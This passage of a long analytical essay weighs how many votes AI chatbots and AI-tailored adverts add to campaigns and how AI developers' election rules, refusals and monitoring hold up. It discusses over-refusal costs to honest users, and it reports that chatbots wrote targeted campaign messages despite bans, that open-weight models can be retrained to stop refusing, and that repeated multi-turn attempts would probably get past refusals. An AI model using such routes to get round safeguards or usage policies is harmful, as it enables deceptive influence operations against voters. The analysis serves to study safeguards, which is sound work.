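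| Volunteer phone calls, Obama's campaign | 350,000 numbers | about 56,000 | 16% |

Vector Political also says that 5% to 10% of people respond. That rate is consistent with its totals if it texts each person several times or if many replies never become conversations. It says that 10% to 20% of those who engage exchange ten or more texts. On these figures, between 0.5% and 2% of the people contacted have a conversation as long as the ones in chatbot trials.

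Taylor won easily, but that does not show that the texts worked. If all 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had a real conversation and moved by 21 percentage points, like the participants in the open conversation about basic income, the texts would have shifted 2,100 votes, or about 0.2 points across everyone who received one. If they moved by 2 points, roughly the effect of the chatbot that argued for Harris in 2024, the texts would have shifted 200 votes. The true effect could be nearer the higher figure because voters know little about the candidates in a court race.

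The first text may also affect people who never reply. In the 2018 trial described by Northeastern Global News, ordinary texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points among everyone assigned to receive them. That is a larger effect than the AI conversations would add even on the generous assumption, though the texts mobilized voters rather than persuading them.

Text messages also reduce AI's advantage over human persuaders. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to messages of about 50 words at human speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told Javaid that the company guides its chatbots to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. They also reply within 30 seconds, in any language, and he calls the result "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". A chatbot that only matched a very good volunteer would still be useful to a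 campaign that has few of them. But a campaign that sends short texts can't reproduce the large effects of long, fact-filled replies.

Restricting what the chatbot can say could weaken its effect further. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a company that organizes for progressive causes, told Javaid that the risk of false statements outweighs the benefits, and that people could provoke a chatbot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Carroll said the Wisconsin assistant relied only on information from Defend Our Courts. This should reduce errors, but it also leaves the chatbot with fewer arguments than a model that can use everything it has learned.

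Campaigns may gain more from what voters tell the chatbot. They can cheaply ask voters by text which issues matter to them, as the group behind the Oregon abortion letter did by survey. However, with a reply rate of 1%, a campaign learns nothing new about the other 99%, and people who answer political texts probably differ from those who don't.

Only a randomized trial could show how many votes these programmes win. No results from such a trial appear to be public, and Javaid reports that campaigns using AI texts prefer not to disclose that they use them.

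*Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (University of Virginia, 2026) describes a related trial planned for WhatsApp, Brazil's main messaging service, during the October 2026 elections. People who distrust electoral institutions would have brief AI conversations designed to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The trial should show whether such conversations work on an app that people use every day, but it measures trust in elections, not votes.

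### When voters know they are talking to AI

Some voters object to AI contact before they have heard any argument. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine that a campaign had contacted them about an issue they cared about. They randomly varied whether a person or an AI chatbot made the contact and whether its purpose was to inform or to persuade.

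In both countries, people considered contact by AI less acceptable, less beneficial, and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and thought worse of the organization behind it. Openly persuasive contact drew a similar negative reaction whether it came from a person or from AI.

Few people reply to the first text, but it could damage the organization's reputation with everyone who reads it. If AI conversations gained an average of 0.2 points of support across everyone contacted, an average loss of 0.2 points from annoyance would cancel the gain. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch studied reactions to an imagined contact, and people who delete the text unread may not react at all.

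Willingness to take part was the only outcome on which AI carried no consistent penalty. Voters may therefore disapprove of AI contact but still be almost as likely to reply. A co-founder of Convos says in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that some people ask more questions and have longer conversations when they know they are talking to AI. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and he has a commercial interest in the claim.

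People who do reply may still discount what a partisan chatbot tells them. In Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison's experiment, people discounted what ChatGPT told them when it seemed politically biased. A local group that people trust might do better than a party, but none of these studies tested that.

An explicit warning makes AI considerably less persuasive. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to an AI set up to change their political views. Some first saw a brief warning that such models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in beliefs by 48% (interval 37% to 60%) and did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

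About half of the effect remained. Carrella and colleagues also found that warnings did not eliminate the advantage of adverts matched to personality. Warnings may reduce the effect less outside a survey, where people can easily skip them, and repeated warnings may become less effective.

Campaigns have little reason to add such a warning themselves. Javaid reports that in California and North Dakota, a campaign's first message must tell people if they are talking to a virtual assistant. But a voter can know this without realizing that the assistant may be choosing its facts to favour one side, which is what Orchinik and Rand's warning told people.

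## An estimate of the extra votes

In the 2025 preprint of their study, Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that winning a vote costs a campaign $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with adverts. This comparison depends on an assumption that strongly favours chatbots, and treating the two methods alike makes adverts cheaper per vote.

### How the study reached its prices

Chen and colleagues began with a survey experiment on in-state tuition for illegal immigrants. Some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the policy, and others discussed it with a chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. The researchers used 5 points as the lasting effect of either method, so the prices differ only because of the cost of reaching people and the share of the effect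 assumed to survive outside a survey.

Campaign practitioners told Chen and colleagues that unskippable YouTube adverts cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents a view. The researchers assumed that in a real campaign such an advert would have 1% of its survey effect, or 0.05 percentage points. The cost per vote is then $0.05 ÷ 0.0005, or $100.

Chen and colleagues ran a small trial in February 2025, spending $199.74 on Meta adverts that invited people to talk to a chatbot. The adverts reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything. Each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising, plus about 5 cents to run the model. They assumed that these conversations had the full 5-point effect, which gives $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74 a vote.

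A month later they offered people $1 to talk. They spent $96.35 on adverts and $168 on gift cards, and 102 people wrote at least one message. This lowered the cost to $53 a vote. But most people who opened the chat wrote nothing, and only 73 wrote two or more messages. The cost rises to $73 a vote if only those 73 people are counted.

The cheapest conversations were with people on Prolific, a survey website, and cost $2.39 each, or $48 a vote. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes spread across the country.

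The published version barely differs from the preprint. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the study appeared in the Journal of Experimental Political Science with a range of $48 to $75 for chatbots and the same $100 for adverts. It gives the number of participants in the first experiment as 5,150 instead of 5,198, and 5,150 is the total of the four groups in the preprint's tables.

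### The one per cent assumption

The 1% came from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. Chen and colleagues told them that a video had moved opinion by 16 points in an experiment and asked how much of that effect would remain a day after someone saw the video as a YouTube advert. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, reasoning that real campaigns often persuade hardly anyone and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They made no such deduction for chatbots, which they acknowledge could overstate what chatbots achieve.

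The table gives the cost per vote if 100%, 14% or 1% of the 5-point effect survives outside the survey.

| Method | Cost per person reached | 100% survives | 14% survives | 1% survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | $1 | $7 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | $74 | $526 | $7,360 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 | $4,780 |

The study compared the advert's figure in the last column with the chatbots' figures in the 100% column. Within any single column, the chatbots cost at least 48 times as much per vote as the advert. If the advert keeps 14% of its effect, the median expert's estimate, it costs $7 a vote, which is less than a chatbot that keeps its entire effect.

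Applying the same discount to adverts and chatbots would probably understate the relative effect of chatbots, because someone who types a reply is paying attention and someone watching YouTube may not be. But if adverts keep 1% of their effect, a chatbot advertised on Meta has to keep 74% of its effect to match them. It might keep less, because Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less than people on Prolific. The median participant in the survey experiment also sent four messages, while the $74 figure counts everyone who sent at least one.

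Other choices in the study also affect the comparison. It priced YouTube adverts at election-year rates but bought its Meta adverts in February 2025, long before the next national election, at about $14 per 1,000 accounts. At $50 per 1,000, the chatbot's votes would have cost about $265 each. On the other hand, the advert's lasting effect came from a three-minute video, while most campaign adverts last 30 or 60 seconds. The study also had only 55 conversations, so chance alone could put the chatbot's cost anywhere from about $58 to $100.

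Newer models lower the chatbot's cost per vote without changing the ranking. On the same immigration policy, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that chatbots in 2025 were about 50% more persuasive than a campaign video. If their lasting effect were 7.5 points instead of 5, a vote would cost $49, still seven times the advert's price at 14%.

A candidate could not win votes for $7 or $49 each, because those are the costs of changing someone's mind about a tuition policy. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate of $170 a vote for television adverts in presidential races, so the 1% assumption gives a more realistic cost for a candidate's adverts than the 14% assumption. The chatbot estimate needs a similar correction. The chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris in 2024 raised her support by 2.1 points. If a third of that effect lasted (0.7 points),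 each vote would cost $526. This is much more expensive than advertising but far cheaper than canvassing, which costs about $2,600 a vote if it has the average effect near a general election.

### A state race with three million voters

A hypothetical candidate for the US Senate has $1 million to spend on persuasion in the last weeks of the campaign, in a state where three million people vote. She first considers a chatbot. If she showed every voter the invitation that offered $1, and they responded as Meta users did in the study (73 real conversations from 8,253 people), about 26,500 would have a conversation. If those conversations raised her support among them by 5 percentage points, she would gain about 1,330 votes for about $97,000.

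But the same $97,000 would win 970 votes if spent on adverts at $100 a vote, so the chatbot adds only 360. At $7 a vote, adverts would win more than 13,000, and she would do better without the chatbot.

The response rate is roughly what real campaigns have seen. The group that texted Wisconsin voters told Wisconsin Public Radio that about 0.9% had replied, and Tadepalli cites a 2026 campaign in which 1.7% did. At 1.7%, the candidate would get 51,000 conversations, or 2,550 votes at 5 points each. However, a reply to a text may be a single word. A university ran Chen and colleagues' adverts, and they warn that people respond more readily to a university than to other senders.

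She could instead use AI to tailor her adverts. Showing one untailored advert to every voter would cost $150,000 and win 1,500 votes, if each view has the 0.05-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed. If tailoring raised that effect by 70%, as matching did in the trial by Tappin and colleagues, it would add 1,050 votes. It would add none if AI tailoring didn't raise the effect, as Hackenburg and Margetts found with GPT-4.

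### Low, middle and high cases

To estimate the total uplift, suppose her best campaign without AI would spend the whole $1 million on a well-tested advert. At 5 cents a view, she could show it 20 million times, or nearly seven times per voter. At $100 a vote, she would gain 10,000 votes, or a third of a percentage point.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget saved on writing and production, then spent on more adverts | 1% | 2% | 5% |
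| Extra effect from tailoring adverts | none | 10% | 70% |
| Lasting effect of a chatbot conversation (points) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 7.5 |
| Conversations she pays for | none | none | 26,500 |
| Extra votes from AI | 100 | 1,200 | 8,200 |
| Share of all voters (points) | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

The savings on writing and the 10% gain from tailoring are guesses. The 10% is consistent with Hackenburg and Margetts's trial, in which GPT-4's tailoring probably added no more than about a seventh. In the low and middle cases, the candidate buys no conversations because a vote won by chatbot would cost her $526. The high case uses an estimate of 7.5 points, based on newer models, and assumes that the effect is just as large outside a survey.

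In the middle case, the savings buy 2% more advertising and tailoring makes all of it 10% more effective, which brings the total to about 11,200 votes. In the high case, $97,000 spent on chatbot conversations wins about 2,000 votes, and the remaining $953,000 spent on tailored adverts wins about 16,200. Nearly all of the high-case uplift comes from tailoring, because the conversations win only about 330 more votes than the same money would have won through tailored adverts.

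She would gain 8,200 votes only if everything went right. Tappin and colleagues found their 70% gain mainly on one of two policies, and the table leaves out the cost of testing adverts on enough voters to learn which advert suits whom. If her best campaign without AI already matched adverts to voters with ordinary machine learning, as Tappin and colleagues did, most of the extra votes in the high case would disappear. The trials of AI-written messages fit better with a result between the low and middle cases.

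Each vote taken from the opponent changes the lead by two, so the three cases could change it by up to about 200, 2,400 and 16,400 votes. Some statewide races have been decided by margins this small.

| Race | Winning margin (votes) | Cases that could have reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona attorney general, 2022 | 280 | Middle and high |
| US Senate, Minnesota, 2008 | 312 | Middle and high |
| President, Arizona, 2020 | 10,457 | High |
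| President, Wisconsin, 2020 | 20,682 | None |

About 2.5 to 3.4 million people voted in each of these races, which were unusually close. In a state with three million voters, even a one-point margin is 30,000 votes.

Many Senate candidates have far more than $1 million, but the vote totals would not grow in proportion to the budget. With $10 million, the candidate could show each voter her advert about 67 times, and the later views would surely do less than the first. It is safer to use the relative gains, in which AI adds 1%, 12% or 82% to the votes the campaign would have won through persuasion anyway. If a larger campaign won 30,000 votes that way, AI would add about 300, 3,700 or 24,600. The last figure would have been enough to change the result in Wisconsin, but it depends on the same optimistic assumptions.

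### What the money buys

AI saves so little in these cases because campaigns spend most of their persuasion money on getting people's attention. In the unpaid Meta trial, each conversation cost $3.68, and running the model accounted for 5 cents of that, or 1.4%. If the model had been free, the cost per vote would have fallen from $74 to $73. In the trial that offered $1, gift cards made up almost two-thirds of the cost.

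Television and online adverts have a similar problem. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, give totals that average about $470,000 an advert. If a conventional advert cost $25,000 to write and film, AI could save at most about 5% of the combined cost, and the campaign would still have to buy the airtime. Many of the adverts may have had small budgets, and the saving on those would be proportionally larger.

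AI can save much more where a campaign pays people to hold conversations. The canvassing candidate in the earlier examples paid $15 for each doorstep conversation, about four times what Chen and colleagues paid for a chatbot conversation. If both kinds of conversation had the average effect of personal contact near a general election, switching to the chatbot would cut the cost of a vote from about $2,600 to $630. But canvassing was not the campaign's cheapest way to persuade people, and the uplift over adverts would still be zero.

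### When both sides have AI

The three cases assume that only one candidate has AI. If her opponent has the same budget and the same tools, he also gains 1,200 votes in the middle case, and the lead does not change. If one side has more money, AI increases its advantage. Suppose she spends $3 million and he spends $1 million, and that each dollar has the same effect. Without AI, she gains 20,000 more votes from persuasion than he does. If both use AI, the difference grows by 12%, to about 22,400.

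A side that adopts AI earlier could benefit until the other catches up. Experts told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that Republicans were adapting to AI faster than Democrats. Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, and that Republicans, who lost heavily, accounted for about 90% of it. He argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if these adverts had worked, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

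This is good evidence against an effect of several points, but it can't rule out even the high case, because an effect of about a quarter of a point would be hidden by a four-point polling error. The spending is also mostly evidence about adverts made with AI, not adverts tailored to each voter. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use AI-generated adverts. Javaid (2026) also says in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help to aim future adverts at very specific audiences. Better data could move a campaign from the low case towards the middle one, but the other side can collect data too.

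If both sides use AI, they may also make voters' attention harder to get. Jessica Alter, who chairs a non-profit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. One voter in Ohio said she sometimes received five a day. If cheap chatbots lead every campaign to text more people, fewer people will reply to any of them. Rival campaigns would then spend more to win the same share of votes, and candidates who could not match that spending would lose votes.

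### What the cases leave out

Small races differ from the Senate example because the cost of writing does not shrink with the number of voters. A school board candidate with $2,000 might spend $500 on someone to write and design her leaflet and the rest on printing. If AI did the writing and design for free, she could print a third more leaflets. The political scientist Louis DeSipio says in UCI's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026) that local candidates rarely have expensive consultants and that AI could help people decide whether to run.

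Voters also know less about these candidates, so each message may persuade more people. But few voters would talk to a chatbot. At the study's response rate, a candidate in a district with 10,000 voters would get 88 conversations. Even if each had a lasting effect of 15 percentage points, she would gain only about 13 votes. That could decide a very close contest, but she could probably have that many conversations herself in a few weekends.

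Cheaper testing might add more votes than tailoring. On the earlier estimate, a campaign that could identify the best of 50 adverts would win about a third more votes from the same airtime than one choosing from five. If AI supplied the extra adverts and the Senate candidate spent another $100,000 on testing them, she would win about 12,000 votes with her remaining $900,000, instead of 10,000. The gain of about 2,000 votes is more than the middle-case uplift. This assumes that AI's adverts vary enough and that the larger test finds the best one.

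The cases also leave out turnout, though Michael Tesler, another political scientist quoted by UCI, expects better microtargeting to help campaigns get people out to vote. If the Senate candidate had her 26,500 conversations with supporters, and each conversation raised a supporter's chance of voting by half a percentage point, she would gain about 130 votes. An ordinary text message, sent without AI to a million supporters, would gain her 2,500 votes if it raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, as it did in the 2018 trial.

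Chatbots may be more useful for building a list of supporters. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, conversations raised the share of people signing a petition by 13 to 20 percentage points, and signing meant agreeing to receive emails. At that rate, 26,500 conversations would yield between 3,400 and 5,200 extra email addresses, and the campaign could write to these people again without paying to reach them. Fundraising looks less promising at this scale. When Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI ask for donations to charity, it raised 21 pence more per person than a control conversation, so the candidate would raise about £5,600 from conversations that cost her $97,000. But participants were donating part of a £1 bonus, and a committed supporter might give much more.

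Foreign governments have different costs and aims, so cost per vote is a poor measure of what AI offers them. Writing convincingly in another language is a larger part of their work, and AI makes that cheap, but they still need an audience. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale for how far they spread. Many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

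*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a more recent operation in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write for small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. They tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories before OpenAI stopped them, and some outlets published them. Writing for these outlets let the operatives reach existing readers without the advertising costs that limit what a campaign can do with a chatbot. No one has measured whether the stories changed any readers' minds, and an operation meant to spread distrust could succeed without moving votes to either candidate.

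## What AI developers forbid and how far the rules hold

OpenAI could stop the Iranian operatives because they were using its own service, where it can monitor and close accounts. Developers have two other ways to limit political uses of their models. One is a usage policy, a set of rules that users accept in return for access. A policy does not block misuse by itself, but a business that depends on a model has good reason to follow it. The other is to train the model to refuse certain requests. Refusals take effect immediately, but they depend on the model detecting a problem from the conversation.

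Suppose a candidate asks a chatbot for ten versions of her leaflet, each for a different age group. Her request may break the developer's policy, but the model may still write the leaflets, and the monitoring software may never flag her account.

### OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban covers both direct and implied advocacy and applies to every user, including people who don't work for a campaign.

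OpenAI lets campaigns use its models to write internal memos, plan events, summarize polls and analyse data. Campaigns may also use the models to help with speeches, scripts and talking points, as long as a person delivers them. They may not use the models to produce campaign emails, texts, robocalls or social media posts, to personalize adverts, or to run a chatbot that talks to voters. OpenAI also forbids using its models to assess which voter should get which message. Using the models to write messages for individual voters or groups of voters breaks the rules even if a person reviews each message before it goes out.

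The rules cover targeting, tailoring and automated conversation. A candidate could still ask ChatGPT to improve her canvassers' script, because people would deliver it at the door, but she probably could not ask it to write the leaflet they leave behind. A small campaign could reasonably be unsure about the leaflet, because OpenAI does not specify how many copies make a message "scaled", and its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) allows campaigns to use its tools for "everyday writing".

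In 2023, OpenAI's rules barred campaigns from generating large volumes of material, aiming material at particular demographic groups and building campaign chatbots. The January 2024 version still mentioned materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". In October 2025, OpenAI adopted one set of rules for all its products and replaced this wording with a short ban on political campaigning in general. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, noted that the ban was broader than OpenAI's public statement on the elections, which objected only to scaled messaging. OpenAI's help article resolves the difference by using the narrower definition.

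OpenAI has also changed its stated reason for the limits. In 2024 it cited uncertainty about the effect of personalized persuasion. It now says in the help article that the limits give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". Good evidence that AI adds few votes would have addressed the first concern, but it would not show whether society has adapted.

OpenAI also refused to run political adverts on ChatGPT during the 2026 elections. It can exempt particular partners from some of its rules, though the example it gives is national security work.

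### Anthropic's narrower rules

Anthropic began with a broader ban and has since dropped most of it. An early version of its policy prohibited businesses from creating "targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums". In February 2024, Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* described a "cautious approach" under which candidates could not build chatbots that pretended to be them, and nobody could use Claude for targeted political campaigns.

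Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, went much further. It barred users from promoting a particular political "candidate, party, issue or position" and from soliciting votes or donations. Taken literally, this ruled out help with writing a letter to the local paper in favour of a new bus lane.

Users complained that the ban interfered with policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced that from 15 September 2025, the company would prohibit only political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or involved "voter and campaign targeting". The new policy prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", which is close to a definition of microtargeting.

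That clause no longer appears in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, the current version took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterm elections. The policy's section on democratic processes is mostly about deception. Users may not fabricate statements or endorsements, spread false information about candidates or voting, use deception or intimidation to keep people from voting, or send voters automated messages that hide their artificial origin.

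Some targeting could still break other rules. Anthropic prohibits collecting private information without permission and using manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their decision-making. It restricts building profiles of individuals for third parties only when the profiles serve a use that the policy already bans. A campaign would apparently be within the rules if it used a lawful voter file to have Claude write each person a truthful letter, and signed the letters itself.

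The table shows how the policies appear to treat a campaign that tells the truth and says who it is.

| May the campaign use the model for this? | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speech for the candidate to give | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| One leaflet for all voters | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes |
| A leaflet tailored to each voter's data | No | No | No | Apparently yes |
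| Choosing which voter gets which leaflet | No | No | No | Apparently yes |
| A chatbot that argues for the candidate | No | No | Not if it uses voter profiles | Yes, if it discloses that it is AI |

Companies that text voters with AI would face very different rules under OpenAI's and Anthropic's current policies. The virtual assistant that Defend Our Courts used in Wisconsin would break OpenAI's rules if it ran on an OpenAI model, even if it was honest. Anthropic's rules would allow it if it gave accurate answers and told people at the start of each conversation that they were talking to AI.

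Accuracy may be harder to achieve than disclosure. Anthropic bans false or misleading information about candidates, parties and policies, and makes no exception for accidental errors. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, only 56% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts. A campaign chatbot with that error rate would break Anthropic's rule.

Anthropic also prohibits planting content in the sources that AI systems draw on while disguising where it came from. This rule covers one way a campaign could influence chatbots' answers without the developer's help. A campaign could still publish accurate pages under its own name and hope that chatbots cite them.

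### Google, Meta, xAI and downloadable models

Other developers had published less when Bernard compared them in June 2026. Google's elections page referred to its rules against deception in search results and adverts, and to YouTube's rules on election misinformation, but did not cover what its chatbot, Gemini, would decline to write. Meta's election statement contained nothing about safeguards for its chatbot or its Llama models. The rules for Llama do prohibit creating or promoting disinformation, a ban that would not cover a truthful leaflet tailored to its reader.

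Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI and cited a San Francisco Standard report that the company's chatbot readily endorses candidates. Among smaller companies, Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, prohibits use for political campaigns, and the French developer Mistral has specific rules on elections.

A campaign that OpenAI turns away can therefore use a different model, probably without losing much persuasive effect. Grok was the least persuasive chatbot in Chen, Kalla and Le's comparison, but it moved opinion on immigrants' tuition fees more than the campaign video did.

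Llama is also an open-weight model, which means Meta publishes its parameters for anyone to download. A campaign can run a copy on its own computers, where Meta can't read the conversations or close an account. The campaign can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Meta's terms still apply, but Meta would have to learn of a violation before it could enforce them.

Open models can be persuasive enough to be useful to campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small version of Llama on enough recorded conversations to make it as persuasive as an older GPT-4o. A usage policy can't prevent this kind of training once a model's parameters are public, and a later version with stronger refusals would not affect the copies people already have.

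### Persuasion as a tracked risk

Developers also test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. OpenAI tracks severe risks of this kind through its Preparedness Framework. Persuasion was one of the four risk categories in the original version, so OpenAI's assessment of its o1 model covered persuasion.

In April 2025, OpenAI said it would stop testing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune. It would instead address the risk through its terms of service and its restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring how people used the models after release.

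These measures cannot replace testing. Comparing each new model with the last one could reveal a large jump in persuasiveness before its release. Monitoring shows which users are breaking the rules, but not whether ordinary conversations have become more persuasive. Regular tests could also have reduced the uncertainty behind OpenAI's 2024 ban, especially if the company had measured changes in people's opinions instead of relying mainly on ratings, as it did for o1.

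Outside researchers have since measured how persuasive many models are, including OpenAI's. They usually get access only when the public does, so a warning from them would come after release.

In a related test before launching Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic checked whether its models could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to see what the models could do, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks.

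Anthropic judged that even these models would need substantial human direction. The test measured whether they could do the work and did not assess whether anyone would have believed the result. But it suggests that safeguards were the main thing keeping the two models from doing most of these tasks, and the user of an open-weight model with similar abilities could remove its safeguards.

### Whether the models refuse

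Enforcement was poor early on. By August 2023, OpenAI's rules already banned campaign material aimed at demographic groups. That month, the Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message encouraging suburban women in their forties to vote for Trump and a case to convince a city dweller in their twenties to vote for Biden, and ChatGPT wrote both. An OpenAI employee told the newspaper that the company wanted to avoid accidentally blocking harmless material, such as a small business's marketing.

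Two years later, the leading chatbots that Chen, Kalla and Le compared still complied with requests for political persuasion in every conversation. In the first experiment, in August 2025, Claude argued its assigned side even though Anthropic's rules still prohibited promoting a political issue or position.

The result shows how far a model's behaviour can differ from the written policy, but it is weaker evidence about microtargeting. The chatbots argued about policies with people who had joined a study, and arguing about a policy in general falls outside OpenAI's current definition of campaigning. A model that refused every such request could not help a student prepare for a debate.

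Anthropic's own test gives much better results, though it measures something different. In April 2026, Anthropic reported testing whether its models would decline 300 harmful election-related requests, such as one for election misinformation, and help with 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one.

The legitimate requests included some for campaign content, so a model could get a perfect score only by fulfilling them. Anthropic's rules still banned voter targeting at the time, but the company gave no separate result for it. In 2024 it had described tests of how well its systems resisted voter profiling and targeting tactics, but it did not publish scores. The 2026 result is good evidence that Claude declines obvious election misinformation, but it does not show how Claude would respond to a request for 32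 leaflets, each written for a different kind of voter.

Opus's perfect score doesn't rule out occasional failures. If a model declines all 300 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 1%. Someone trying to get around the safeguards will also write different requests from those in the test.

Longer conversations were harder for the models. Anthropic simulated the step-by-step tactics people use to run influence operations with fake personas or fabricated content. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one inappropriate response from Sonnet and a 46% chance from Opus. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated ones give the monitoring system more chances to detect misuse, but refusals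 alone would probably not stop a persistent user.

OpenAI's ban is particularly hard to build into a model because it depends on what happens to the text afterwards. The company tells campaigns to ask whether they are creating a workflow that produces messages at scale or automates their distribution. A request to explain a candidate's health policy to a retired nurse looks the same whether the user is writing to an aunt or will repeat the request for 50,000 other people. If the user spread those requests over separate conversations, the pattern would be even harder to detect from within any one of them, though the developer could detect it across the whole account.

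### What monitoring finds

Both companies use software and human investigators to look for such patterns. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) listed automated detection with human review, audits of how developers used its models, and changes to users' prompts on Claude.ai. In extreme cases, the company suspended accounts. It also worked with Amazon and Google, whose cloud services offer Claude to other businesses.

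Anthropic has reported very little election misuse. In its October 2026 analysis of 250,000 conversations, it reported that about five (0.002%) contained requests that broke its election rules. In December, the company wrote that misuse had "remained rare" during the midterms.

These figures don't measure how much campaigns used Claude to target voters. The October percentages cover Claude.ai, the consumer app, but a company that texts voters with AI would normally connect its own software to a model. Such a company could hold thousands of conversations a day, and none would be in the sample. The count also includes only prohibited uses that the analysis detects, so it would leave out a request for truthful material promoting a candidate to all voters.

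The misuse that developers describe is mostly covert. Anthropic acted against a foreign-operated network that had tried to use AI for fabricated news, according to *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026), an article in The News International. OpenAI has regularly published misuse reports since February 2024, and its investigators look particularly for covert influence operations. Google also investigates such operations, but Bernard noted that Google's recent bulletin mentioned none that had used the company's own generative AI.

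Investigators can recognize these operations by their fake accounts and invented journalists. An open campaign that uses AI to tailor its letters lacks these signs, and its texts look like ordinary political writing. In its election post, OpenAI promises to restrict or terminate access when it finds abuse, but it gives no example of a domestic campaign that lost access for sending messages at scale. For such campaigns, the ban probably works mainly by deterring companies that don't want to build a business on a model they could lose access to weeks before an election.

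## Do the refusals fit the danger?

A ban that mainly deters companies willing to follow rules makes sense only if it prevents more harm than it causes by denying help to honest users. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, includes most of the factors needed for this comparison. Under it, Claude should weigh how likely a request is to lead to harm, how severe and widespread the harm would be, and how much difference Claude's help would make. It also includes a warning that refusing is never automatically the safe choice, because honest people lose something each time.

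### A test for refusals

For political messages, these considerations come down to a rough formula:

harm prevented = extra effect of AI × harm per person affected × share of misusers who cannot get the help elsewhere

A refusal fits the danger if it prevents more harm than it does to legitimate users. A model usually can't check who is asking, so Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them.

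Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 users want to deceive voters, and that each would mislead 20 more people with the model's help. If 80% of those 50 would switch to another model when refused, refusing protects 200 voters. The other 950 users are honest, and each loses an hour finding another way to do the work. Honest users therefore lose almost five hours for each voter protected. There is no agreed way to weigh lost hours against misled voters, so the arithmetic shows the tradeoff but can't settle whether to refuse. If the model could decline only the requests that contain a false claim, it would protect most of the same voters and take almost no time from the honest users.

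Because people can turn to other models, a refusal prevents less misuse and also hinders legitimate campaigning less, though probably not equally. Someone running a covert operation expects refusals and will look for a way round them, while a parish volunteer may just give up.

The harm per person matters as much as the number of votes. In the middle case for the Senate candidate, AI added about 1,200 votes among three million. But a voter who changes her mind after reading a truthful advert has not been harmed. Estimates of extra votes therefore put an upper limit on the harm tailored messages could do through elections, and the actual harm depends on how the campaign won those votes.

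### Six requests

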